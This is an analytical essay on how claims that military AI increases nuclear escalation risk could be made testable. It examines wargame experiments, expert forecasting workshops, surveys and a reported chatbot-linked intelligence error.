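# Research designs that could make AI nuclear escalation claims more testable

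## The claims and what a test of them would require

Nuclear escalation is the growth of a crisis or a conventional war to the point where a state uses nuclear weapons. Nine states have these weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military artificial intelligence (AI), and many analysts argue that the investment in AI makes nuclear war more likely. Others are less sure whether AI raises or lowers the risk. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. Most of this debate relies on scenarios, analogies and expert opinion. Researchers have better tools, including wargames with randomly assigned players and archival work on older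 automation, but they can only test claims that are precise enough to be proved wrong.

Public attention has focused mainly on the launch order. In 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI systems should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons (Keating 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reported that just over half of nuclear-armed states had explicitly committed to human control. Such a commitment does not cover the information and advice that reach the human before the decision.

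### Where AI enters a nuclear decision

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. The process begins with early warning, for which the United States already uses semi-automated tools to detect and track possible missile launches. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how officers process, verify and present sensor data. A much larger body of ordinary intelligence surrounds the warning system. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes a less visible danger there, which is that AI may give leaders false confidence in their picture of events.

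The use of AI in targeting is further along. According to reporting that Keating cites, Palantir's AI command system, Maven, made it possible for the US military to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. Nuclear planners worry that the same methods could be used against missile launchers and submarines.

AI can also advise leaders through decision-support systems, which are software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person makes the decision. The SIPRI paper by Chernavskikh and Palayer divides these into systems that organise data (descriptive), estimate what will happen next (predictive) or recommend a course of action (prescriptive). Even a system that recommends nothing can influence a leader, because its layout and phrasing can bias how the leader interprets a situation. Software can use the laws of physics to compute where a ballistic missile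 will land, but deterrence depends on reading an adversary's intentions, which follow no such laws.

AI used outside the nuclear forces can also affect nuclear decisions. Conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, which specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A drone or cyberattack aimed at such a system's conventional functions also hits its nuclear ones. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. A few nuclear weapons may themselves become autonomous. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly steer itself once deployed.

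Accounts of how far AI has entered nuclear systems date quickly. In 2021 the political scientist James Johnson wrote that no state had integrated AI into nuclear targeting, command or launch. By September 2026 Isabelle Williams, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), wrote that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. She also wrote that governments had only a limited grasp of the risks.

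### Escalation that nobody intended

Escalation usually means a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict past a threshold that at least one side considers significant. It is deliberate when a state means to cross the threshold. It is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but does not intend to escalate, typically because the other side places the threshold somewhere else. It is accidental when no one ordered the act. Catalytic escalation occurs when a third party sets two rivals against each other.

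Johnson's *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021) offers the fullest theoretical account of how AI might cause inadvertent escalation. It starts from three causes that Barry Posen identified at the end of the Cold War. The first is the security dilemma, in which a state arms for defence, its rival cannot tell defence from offence, and each step makes both less safe. The second is the fog of war, the confusion of gathering and interpreting information during fighting. The third is offensive military doctrine, which sends conventional forces against targets that matter to the enemy's nuclear deterrent. Johnson argues that AI aggravates all three by making conventional weapons better at finding nuclear forces, flooding leaders with data of doubtful origin and shortening the time they have to think.

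He holds that whether AI-aided weapons could disarm an opponent matters less than whether the opponent believes they could, so a researcher can vary that belief without changing the weapons' capabilities. He also concedes that the categories overlap, since a false alarm can lead to a deliberate launch. Because an observer can't classify an act by seeing it alone, the study has to record what the actors intended and what they thought the other side intended.

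### The five claims

One can extract five separate causal claims from this literature. The claims involve different causes and outcomes, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others, but writers often combine them under the phrase "AI raises escalation risk".

Claim (a) is that advice from an AI decision-support system makes decision-makers more willing to escalate, so that they make more forceful choices than they otherwise would have. The mechanism is mainly automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Opaque models make checking harder, and fluent natural language adds to the bias by leading users to overrate what a system can do. The direction of the effect is uncertain, though. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 roundtable introduction in the Texas National Security Review, points out that trust in new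 technology swings between overconfidence and irrational scepticism. A sceptical leader might ignore the machine's advice, including correct advice to stay calm.

In claim (b), the cause of escalation is speed. Machine-driven operations move faster than staffs can deliberate, so people short of time rely on mental shortcuts and escalate where a longer discussion would have held them back. The danger should vary between countries. Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to fire within minutes, on warning of an attack. China and India typically store warheads apart from launchers in peacetime, which would delay a launch regardless of the software. A reasonable counterargument is that leaders may have more time to deliberate if AI picks out the relevant information sooner.

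Claim (c) is that AI could tempt a state to launch a counterforce strike, which is an attack on the enemy's military capabilities, here its nuclear forces. Such a strike makes sense only if the attacker expects to leave the enemy little to retaliate with. AI-aided surveillance and targeting may make a state more confident of this, and so lead it to launch a strike it would otherwise have thought too dangerous. The roundtable adds that an attacker with good conventional weapons may expect the victim to hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer doubt that large arsenals will become vulnerable in the near term, but they worry more about small ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan.

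Claim (d) covers the victim's side of the same problem. A government that fears losing its command system, or contact with its forces, may automate the launch of its weapons or turn to pre-delegation, which means giving lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. The mechanism is the pressure to "use it or lose it". Unlike the other outcomes, this one is usually a peacetime policy, adopted over months or years.

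In claim (e), a crisis starts when an autonomous vessel or aircraft does something its owner did not order, or when the victim of an attack blames the wrong state. In either case, a state infers hostile intent and responds. Johnson describes a catalytic version in which a third party hacks a state's nuclear command system under a false flag, and the victim mistakes the intrusion for the start of a rival's first strike. He also cites the aftermath of a 2019 terrorist attack in Kashmir, when doctored images and false stories on social media fed calls in India for retaliation against Pakistan. He acknowledges that the effect of such techniques in a nuclear crisis is "empirically untested".

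### What makes a claim testable

A testable claim specifies a treatment (the feature the researcher varies between groups), a comparison (what the other group gets instead), an outcome that two observers would record in the same way, and a population (the people or states to which the claim applies). It also specifies in advance a result that would count against it.

Much of the published literature fails on the last point because it claims only that something "could" happen. Chernavskikh and Palayer, for example, write that the pace of AI-driven warfare "could compress the timelines of decision makers" and so make misperception and overreaction more likely. This is a reasonable warning, but as a hypothesis it is compatible with any finding, since "could" remains true even if the effect never occurs. The claim also combines two causal steps, from AI to lost time and from lost time to overreaction,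 and does not specify how much time leaders would have had without AI.

A falsifiable version of the claim is that, when officers with crisis-staff experience play the leadership of a nuclear-armed state, teams with AI-assisted operations will spend fewer minutes discussing each major decision than teams using ordinary staff work in the same scenario, and will more often strike the adversary's territory or put nuclear forces on alert.

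Here two results would count against the claim. If the AI-assisted teams talk for just as long as the others, the first step is wrong. If they talk less but escalate no more than the others, the second step is wrong. Another group, with ordinary staff work but the same shorter time limit as the AI-assisted teams, would help separate claim (b) from claim (a). If that group escalates as much as the AI-assisted teams do, time pressure alone is enough to explain the difference. The researchers would also have to state beforehand what size of difference they would treat as negligible. Otherwise a defender of the claim could reply that the effect was there but the study was too small to detect it.

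The same treatment works for the rest. The entries below are one possible set of choices for each claim.

| Claim | Treatment and comparison | Outcome | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) AI advice | A recommendation from an AI system, against the same recommendation from human staff | Force of the option chosen, on a fixed scale | Players with AI advice choose equal or milder options |
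| (b) Speed | AI-assisted operations, against ordinary staff work | Minutes of discussion; strikes and alerts | Discussion does not shrink, or shrinks without more escalation |
| (c) Targeting confidence | High confidence, credited to AI, in locating enemy launchers, against low confidence | Orders to strike nuclear forces | Players strike at the same rate at either level |
| (d) Fear for command systems | Evidence that AI-aided attack could cut command links, against no such evidence | Automated launch or pre-delegation | Leaders protect the links and keep launch authority where it was |
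| (e) Encounters and false blame | An incident with an uncrewed craft, against the same incident with a crewed one; a misattributed attack, against one with no named culprit | Retaliation, mobilisation, alert | Responses are the same or milder |

Each row involves a debatable choice. In row (a), holding the recommendation constant isolates the effect of its source. But real AI systems may recommend different things from human staff, and studying that would require a different comparison. The choice of population matters as much, because a finding about lone decision-makers might not apply to China, where a nuclear strike order may require a collective decision. In France, Russia and the United States, the leader alone can order a strike.

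### Why direct evidence is missing

Researchers cannot test these claims directly by comparing how often wars went nuclear with and without AI, because no war between nuclear-armed states has ever gone nuclear. The only wartime use of nuclear weapons was in 1945, against a country that had none. The use of AI is also hard to observe, because states keep their warning and command systems secret and outsiders usually cannot tell what AI those systems contain.

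The war in Ukraine provides only limited evidence about AI and nuclear escalation. It has involved drones, cyberattacks and hypersonic missiles in a conflict with a nuclear power, and *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that these have so far not contributed to nuclear escalation. This is some evidence against the more alarming forecasts. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and fear of the Russian and Western arsenals may explain the restraint, in which case we can learn little about AI from it.

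The closest thing to a real case is an incident that CNN reported in September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated through the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, and one of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". The forces stood down after officials determined that an analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo, according to AFP's account in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

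This looks like claim (a), and partly claim (e). It is worth taking seriously, but it is one case, from unnamed sources, with no comparison. Keating observes that the public does not know how the analyst used the chatbot or how anyone caught the mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told him that bad intelligence officers existed before AI. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. Testing that comparison would require counting false reports with and without AI, and how many each kind of checking stopped. False alarms also happen without AI. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, a bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, triggered alerts across the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm for the start of a war sounded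 by mistake, and an officer recognised the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

So researchers work with substitutes, which can be weak in internal or external validity. Internal validity is how safely one can attribute a study's result to the treatment alone. Random assignment helps because the groups then differ only by chance and by the treatment. External validity is how far a result holds for people and situations outside the study, which in this field means real leaders in a real crisis. An experiment with volunteers can have strong internal validity but weak external validity, because their choices have no deadly consequences. The ship incident is stronger on external validity because it really happened, but weaker on internal validity because nobody can say what would have happened without the chatbot.

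### How little expert judgement settles

When neither history nor experiment is available, governments ask experts and act on their answers. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence in autumn 2022 put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 per cent if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson, and this fear apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) is the most careful attempt to find out how much experts agree on such probabilities.

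The researchers ran three one-day workshops in 2024, on US conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. The thirty-six participants included nuclear policy specialists, country specialists and forecasters with strong track records. Each workshop considered four invented crises set in 2029, all of which began with twenty-five deaths (threshold 0). The later thresholds were 100 additional deaths (1), an adversary nuclear alert (2), adversary nuclear use in the region (3), US nuclear use (4) and adversary nuclear use against a US state (5). Participants estimated conditional probabilities rather than estimating the chance of nuclear war directly. Each estimate, written p(m,n), was the probability that a crisis that has reached threshold m will go from there to n. Participants had to estimate every step between neighbouring thresholds, and could add estimates if they thought a crisis might skip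 one. They discussed how escalation might unfold but did not share their estimates, to avoid anchoring one another.

Along the path that takes every rung in turn, the probability of reaching the top is a product:

p(0,1) × p(1,2) × p(2,3) × p(3,4) × p(4,5)

With skipped rungs there are sixteen possible paths, and the total is the sum over all of them.

The experts' estimates hardly overlapped. For one of the China scenarios, their estimates that the crisis would end in a nuclear attack on a US state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis replayed once a second, the attack would happen after eleven seconds on average according to one expert's estimates, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe according to another's. The spread was so wide that the researchers could not say whether the North Korean, Russian or Chinese scenarios were more dangerous. The experts'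 areas of expertise made no difference to their estimates.

Multiplication explains some of the spread in the estimates. An expert who gives each of the five steps a 10 per cent chance arrives at 1 in 100,000, while one who gives each step 1 per cent arrives at 1 in 10 billion, so a tenfold disagreement per step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement overall. The researchers attach no meaning to the gap between two extremely small numbers, since both amount to "this will not happen". But multiplication does not explain why participants disagreed about the route to all-out war. On average, experts gave a probability of 0.70 to 0.75 that such a war, if it came, would follow the path they each considered most likely, yet the group named at least five different most likely paths for every scenario. In one North Korean case, one participant was almost certain that the crisis would jump straight from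 the lowest level of escalation to the highest, and another was certain that it would pass through every level.

The researchers acknowledge that some participants struggled with conditional probability throughout, and that making only the neighbouring steps compulsory may have nudged people towards the rung-by-rung path. They also regret giving each workshop a different pair of countries, which ruled out direct comparison between groups. Even with these faults, the study still seems to count against the idea that experts broadly know the answer. Forecasters normally improve by checking their predictions against events, and here there are almost no events to check.

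Hu, Kamel and Story (2026), in *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, report an expert forecast of 1.3 per cent for a US-China nuclear exchange by 2030, rising to 3.4 per cent if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and falling to 1.1 per cent if it does not. The forecast usefully names a cause and a comparison, which most claims about AI do not, but its precision is questionable. The Carnegie Endowment researchers advise forecasters to give one significant figure, or perhaps only the nearest order of magnitude, and to state the uncertainty openly.

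The researchers did not design their study to measure the effect of AI, but it points to nuclear alerts as an outcome that such a study could use. The estimates implied a probability of 0.4 to 0.45 that an adversary's nuclear alert, if one came, would come before the death toll had grown by 100. Alerts, unlike nuclear attacks, have happened in several real crises, so they are far more practical to study. The researchers also suggest adding forecasting to a wargame, with players on both sides estimating the chance of nuclear use as the crisis unfolds, to see how the estimates change and whether the two teams agree.

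## Wargames run as experiments with human players

Players in a wargame make crisis decisions themselves instead of forecasting what leaders would do. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that a wargame has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Militaries have long used such games, and a memorable one can influence policy. The American game Proud Prophet ended in 1983 with a simulated nuclear exchange. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) recounts that this outcome shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

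Proud Prophet can't show what caused that ending, because nobody replayed it with one thing changed. Experimental wargames allow that comparison because researchers run the same game many times and randomly assign players or teams to versions that differ in one or a few features.

### Turning a game into an experiment

In a seminar-style wargame, invited experts discuss a crisis and choose a response, and a team of referees decides what happens next. In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) object that organisers often run these games only once, with players from similar backgrounds, and that the referees' judgements make exact repetition impossible. In Lawfare, Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum of the University of California, Berkeley, list the three main uses of wargames as teaching, exploration and analysis. These problems matter less for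 the first two. An article in War on the Rocks argues that when a game runs only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why the players decided, so organisers need to question them carefully afterwards. Organisers can use the answers to form a good hypothesis about AI, but not to test it.

To turn the game into a test, researchers first fix the scenario, so that every team reads the same briefing. They often invent the countries too. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) explain that they used invented states in the International Crisis Wargame, a study of cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, so that current and former officials could play without worrying about revealing secrets. They also hoped to keep opinions about one real country from colouring the results. This only partly worked, as 59 per cent of players said afterwards that they had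 thought of a particular country, although they named many different ones. Invented states also lack the history and voters that may restrain or provoke a real government.

Random assignment makes hawks, nuclear specialists and careless readers equally likely to end up in any group, but it doesn't make the players resemble presidents. Team games also yield fewer decisions than players, because each team makes one joint decision. A hundred players in teams of five provide only twenty decisions to compare.

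The opponent is harder to standardise. If two teams each play against a live rival, their games diverge after the first turn and they end up responding to different crises. The International Crisis Wargame avoided this by having each team write a plan that no opponent answered. Other designers script an opponent that escalates on schedule whatever the players do. With either design, researchers cannot observe the spiral in which each side misreads and responds to the other, which is central to theories of inadvertent escalation. Schneider and colleagues worried that players with only one move would make one-off gestures, but they were partly reassured by the many plans that said what the team would do next depending on the rival's response.

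AI may be able to play an opponent that reacts to human players. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-operated Russian team in an Arctic crisis. The institute wanted to know whether an off-the-shelf system, with a little preparation, could credibly simulate a state. In an experiment, researchers would also have to check that the system treats every group alike, because differences in its behaviour would otherwise act as a second treatment.

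A fixed menu of actions lets two observers record a decision in the same way. Letchford and colleagues add that the menu should be neutral, with some options that would support the hypothesis and some that would not. But a menu can suggest actions players would never have thought of and exclude ones they would have invented. Schneider and colleagues therefore asked players for a written plan as well as ticked boxes, and most of their evidence on pre-delegation comes from those plans.

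Repetition also limits what a game can offer, because one that researchers can run dozens or hundreds of times has to be short, cheap and open to whoever is willing to play. Letchford and colleagues concede that their game, SIGNAL, lacks both the battlefield realism of a tactical wargame and the contact with professional policymakers that a seminar game offers.

### The International Crisis Wargame

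The International Crisis Wargame put teams of mostly four to six players in charge of Our State, which faced an equally strong nuclear-armed rival called Other State. Players chose cabinet roles such as head of state, defence minister and intelligence adviser. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, and declares the region its own. In the second, it invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using nuclear weapons pre-emptively. For each scenario, the team chose from a list of sixteen actions and explained its aims in writing. Each player then answered a survey. The session took about three hours.

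The series ran from 2017 to 2020, according to Schneider's archive entry, *International Crisis Stability War Game*. In 115 teams, 580 people played online and in places including the US Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. Most were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience, but only 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts.

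The researchers varied two features, which produced four groups. Teams with the "exploit" could hack Other State's nuclear command and control. The attack would probably succeed, and it would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams with the "vulnerability" learned that Other State had the same kind of access to their own system. Some teams had both, some had only one, and a control group had neither. The researchers made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one is likely to be. If it had no effect on players, the researchers could conclude that weaker ones wouldn't matter.

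They also set out rival predictions. If fear of losing control makes states strike first, teams with only the vulnerability should have used nuclear weapons most. If uncertainty makes states cautious, those teams should have held back. If misplaced confidence is the danger, the teams with the exploit should have been the most aggressive.

In the first scenario, most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive moves. A third of teams put their nuclear forces on alert, and none used nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, 81 per cent went on alert and 85 per cent launched air attacks, but only 9 per cent used nuclear weapons.

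| Group | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 0% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 0% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither (control) | 28% | 0% | 0% |

In the second scenario, almost 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit went on alert, and the teams with only the vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

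This counts against the idea that a state strikes first because it fears losing control of its weapons. No team's plan gave the vulnerability as a reason for nuclear use. Many players said it had made them more careful, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would launch.

The exploit made players bolder. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the exploit-only teams used it, as did 92 per cent of the teams that had both features. Forty-three teams' written plans described a counterforce campaign, and thirty-nine of those included a cyberattack on the rival's nuclear command. Nineteen combined the cyberattack with other kinds of attack. One team planned to disable Other State's command system, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes and then force it to surrender.

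The result supports the reasoning behind claim (c), that a state confident it can disarm its enemy is more willing to attack, but I would be cautious about the percentages.

Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons (9 per cent of at most 115), so a few different decisions would have changed the table noticeably. The researchers also controlled which teams had the exploit, but did not vary how confident teams were in it. The two handouts described the chances of success in nearly the same words, yet players seemed to trust their own weapon more than they feared the enemy's. Schneider and colleagues infer overconfidence from this and from the surveys. To test claim (c) directly, researchers would give some teams a more confident estimate of success than others.

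A little over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their second plan anyway. This probably reduced the measured differences, because these teams were behaving like the exploit groups. The game may have given them the idea, since every team received a handout about access to the rival's command system, even if the team was told only that it had none.

### Automation and pre-delegation in the written plans

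Claim (d) is that a government that fears for its command system may automate its launch decisions or delegate them in advance. Schneider and colleagues report that many teams did this to offset the command system's vulnerability. One team gave lower-level commanders authority to launch nuclear retaliation after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell Other State it had done so. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch if Other State used nuclear weapons or if Our State lost the war. A third invoked a "dead hand", the nickname of a Soviet system for launching nuclear weapons automatically.

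The teams meant these plans as deterrence, because an enemy gains little from cutting the command links if the weapons will launch anyway. But under the first team's orders, a hack, or a malfunction that a local commander mistakes for one, could start a nuclear war. The vulnerability didn't tempt players to strike first, but it led some to accept a higher risk of accidental or inadvertent use.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on alerts. It consists mainly of quotations from plans, with no comparison of how often each of the four groups automated or delegated, so it doesn't measure how much the vulnerability contributed. Other teams planned to patch the flaw or demonstrate that the system could withstand an attack, which would count against claim (d). Players also made these decisions within a three-hour session, in the middle of a crisis, whereas claim (d) is mainly about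 peacetime policy.

A cyberattack is also only a proxy for AI. In claim (c), AI helps a state find missile launchers and submarines, while the exploit stopped the weapons from launching without anyone having to find them. Many players chose the exploit because they considered it covert and less escalatory than other options. An air strike guided by AI may not have that appeal. Players also knew they might lose their access, which gave them a reason to hurry, whereas a surveillance advantage could last for years.

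The proxy works better for claim (d), where the cause is fear of losing the command links. AI might increase that fear by making cyberattacks more effective. But no one in the game received advice from an AI system or had to keep up with one, so the results provide no evidence about claims (a) and (b).

### Games that put AI in the scenario

*Algorithmic Stability* reports on two games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023. The 29 players all had at least ten years of national security experience. They advised Green State in a crisis with its nuclear rival, Purple State, over a small country allied to Green. One group knew the extent of Purple's AI capabilities, which roughly matched Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how much or how Purple used it. Everything else was the same, including a script in which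 Purple escalated from a political crisis to limited missile strikes and then to conventional attacks across the region.

In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the kinds of responses they chose, how forceful those responses were, which part of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. This means that any differences were small enough to be due to chance.

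One comparison did show a significant difference. After Purple's large attack in the third round, players who didn't know the extent of Purple's AI chose a more aggressive conventional response. They argued that a stronger response would make up for what they didn't know and might end the crisis sooner. Players in the other group preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out.

CSIS concludes that its findings on crisis strategy contradict the view of AI as inherently escalatory. The design can't support this, because both groups faced a rival with AI and differed in what they knew about it. CSIS suggests adding a group whose rival has no AI. With only 29 players, the games could have missed any effect that wasn't large. Players also discussed their choices in the same room, so one persuasive player could have swayed several others. These problems affect the third-round result too,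 and it could be a fluke, since it was the only significant difference among at least six comparisons. The result is still worth testing again because it fits Johnson's argument that what a state believes about its rival's technology can matter more than the technology.

For *Human vs. Machine*, a larger game from Stanford, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which Chinese militia boats crowd an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, teams set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew had trained with it. The second move began after the president had used the weapon in automatic mode, regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese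 militia. Teams then planned a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

China's posture had a detectable effect on the human teams, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. An earlier version of the study, with 107 experts in 21 teams, shows why more runs are useful. Lamparth and colleagues saw a tendency for accuracy to matter in that version, although it was not statistically significant. They reported no effect of accuracy after more than doubling the number of teams.

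The misfire resembles the accident in claim (e), but the game didn't test that claim, which is about how the victim responds, because the players led the country whose weapon had misfired. Every team also had the same AI failure, so there was no comparison group in which a person made the mistake. A follow-up could fix both problems by having players lead the country that suffered the casualties and telling half the teams that a human gunner was to blame.

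Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate whole teams playing the game. The three date from 2023 and 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced them, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 was more likely than the two later models to fire on Chinese vessels. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their decisions.

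The study also shows how much results can depend on how researchers classify players' options. For the second move, the researchers counted only diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalatory, while defending, deterring and gathering foreign intelligence all counted as aggressive. Human teams that had been de-escalatory in the first move were "aggressive" in the second 65 per cent of the time, but this figure is less alarming given how much the category includes. Lamparth and colleagues call the classification subjective and use it only to compare humans with models.

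### Advice that players distrusted

None of these games gave players an AI adviser, so none of them tested claim (a). An exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organisation, came closer. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise, in which participants advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. Over several rounds, AI's role in the nuclear command system grew from combining data from different sources to supporting decisions, and then to helping with targeting. One round dealt with attacks on the decision-support system.

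Participants discounted the AI tools' output and said they had more confidence in human sources. They asked how accurate the algorithms were, who had tested them and whether an enemy had corrupted the data. Some wanted to move money from AI research into conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems. If leaders behaved like this, automation bias would be a smaller danger than claim (a) implies, because they would be unlikely to escalate on a recommendation they didn't trust.

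That is weak evidence against claim (a). Rautenbach, who wants more experimental wargames on AI decision support, notes that this exercise was not one. It did not compare responses to the same advice from a human and from a machine, and Wehsener and colleagues leave the size of the gap in trust to later research. They also included AI researchers among the participants and believe that decision-makers with little technical background would probably have produced very different results. The AI researchers knew which questions to ask, and a leader without such people present might ask fewer.

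The policymakers tended to distrust systems they found hard to understand, but Wehsener and colleagues think familiarity may reduce that distrust. They published in early 2023, when few officials had much experience with chatbots. Participants also raised the possibility of automation bias, and worried that policymakers might mistrust a system when it was right and trust it when it was wrong. An experiment could test this by comparing how players respond to the same advice from an AI system and from human staff, as long as some of the advice was wrong and some of it urged restraint.

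### A survey and a game that disagreed

The SIGNAL study shows that the choice of method can change the answer, though it isn't about AI. It examined whether "tailored" nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Tailored weapons include precise low-yield warheads and weapons that mainly produce an electromagnetic pulse, which disables electronics. Some strategists think such weapons strengthen deterrence because a threat to use them is more believable. Others fear that leaders will be more willing to use them.

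In the online version of SIGNAL, three players run neighbouring countries and compete over five rounds to build infrastructure, gain resources and avoid losing territory. Each round begins with a signalling phase, in which players place tokens on the map and lay cards face down to show where they might act, though they can bluff. They then decide which actions to carry out. Two of the three countries have nuclear weapons. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analysed 425 games. In 209 of them the nuclear powers had only high-yield weapons, and in 216 they had tailored weapons as well. The players included people from a university laboratory's participant pool and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks.

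Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed people using scenarios modelled on the game. Tailored weapons significantly increased the likelihood of escalation in the survey, but in the game the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. In both, people used low-yield weapons as a substitute for high-yield ones.

The survey produced the larger effect here, and careless respondents are an unlikely explanation. When Schneider and colleagues ran an online version of their wargame alongside a matching survey, 97.5 per cent of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73 per cent of survey respondents. But people who misunderstand a treatment usually respond to it less, which would make the survey's effect smaller. It seems more likely that the game gave players other things to think about. They had two live rivals, one of whom could respond with nuclear weapons, and they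 could win without fighting. The two methods may also have drawn different kinds of people.

Nobody knows which answer is closer to what leaders would do. A survey showing that machine advice makes people choose more force would therefore be a reason to run a game, but would not settle the matter by itself. The SIGNAL team also built a board game and a refereed tabletop exercise on the same theme, which Lakkaraju and Reddie present as ways to check one method against another.

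### The objection that nobody will die

Players know that their decisions won't kill anyone. They may also want something to happen after spending an afternoon on the game, and a handout about a new weapon may encourage them to use it. If so, players will be more aggressive than real leaders, and the results will exaggerate the danger of escalation.

Random assignment partly solves this problem, because if every player is somewhat too bold, the rate of nuclear use will be too high in all groups, but the difference between groups can still be right. The 9 per cent in the International Crisis Wargame should therefore not be read as a forecast. But the difference will be misleading if the treatment itself makes players bolder for reasons that wouldn't apply to a leader. That could have happened in this game, since the exploit was an appealing new gadget and the vulnerability was only a warning.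 Researchers could check by giving the control group an equally appealing weapon that has no effect on nuclear forces.

Defenders of wargames also point to immersion. Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Schneider, in *Wargaming for international relations research*, stress the method's ecological validity, or how closely a study's setting resembles the real one. The strategist Thomas Schelling recalled games so absorbing that participants treated the crisis as if it could be real. The comprehension scores support the more modest claim that players pay attention. Experimental control can remove some of what makes a game absorbing. Schneider's own definition of a wargame includes consequences, yet in the International Crisis Wargame nothing a team did in the first scenario affected the second.

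Reddie gives players something to lose. In the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019), he says that survey respondents have "no skin in the game", whereas players with conditions for winning are more likely to reveal how they would really respond. This probably makes people try harder, but they are trying to protect a score, which can only stand in for a city if the game deducts enough points for losing one.

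Group deliberation is a more convincing reply, because real leaders usually have advisers and a team can restrain a reckless member. One player in the International Crisis Wargame reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal". But such restraint could make a game too cautious to model the United States, where the president can order a strike alone.

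Only 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons against an invader that was threatening to use its own, fewer than we would expect if games simply rewarded aggression. Schneider and colleagues see this restraint as evidence that the taboo against nuclear use remains strong. But the restraint is hard to interpret, because players face no real consequences either for launching or for refusing to launch and letting the country fall.

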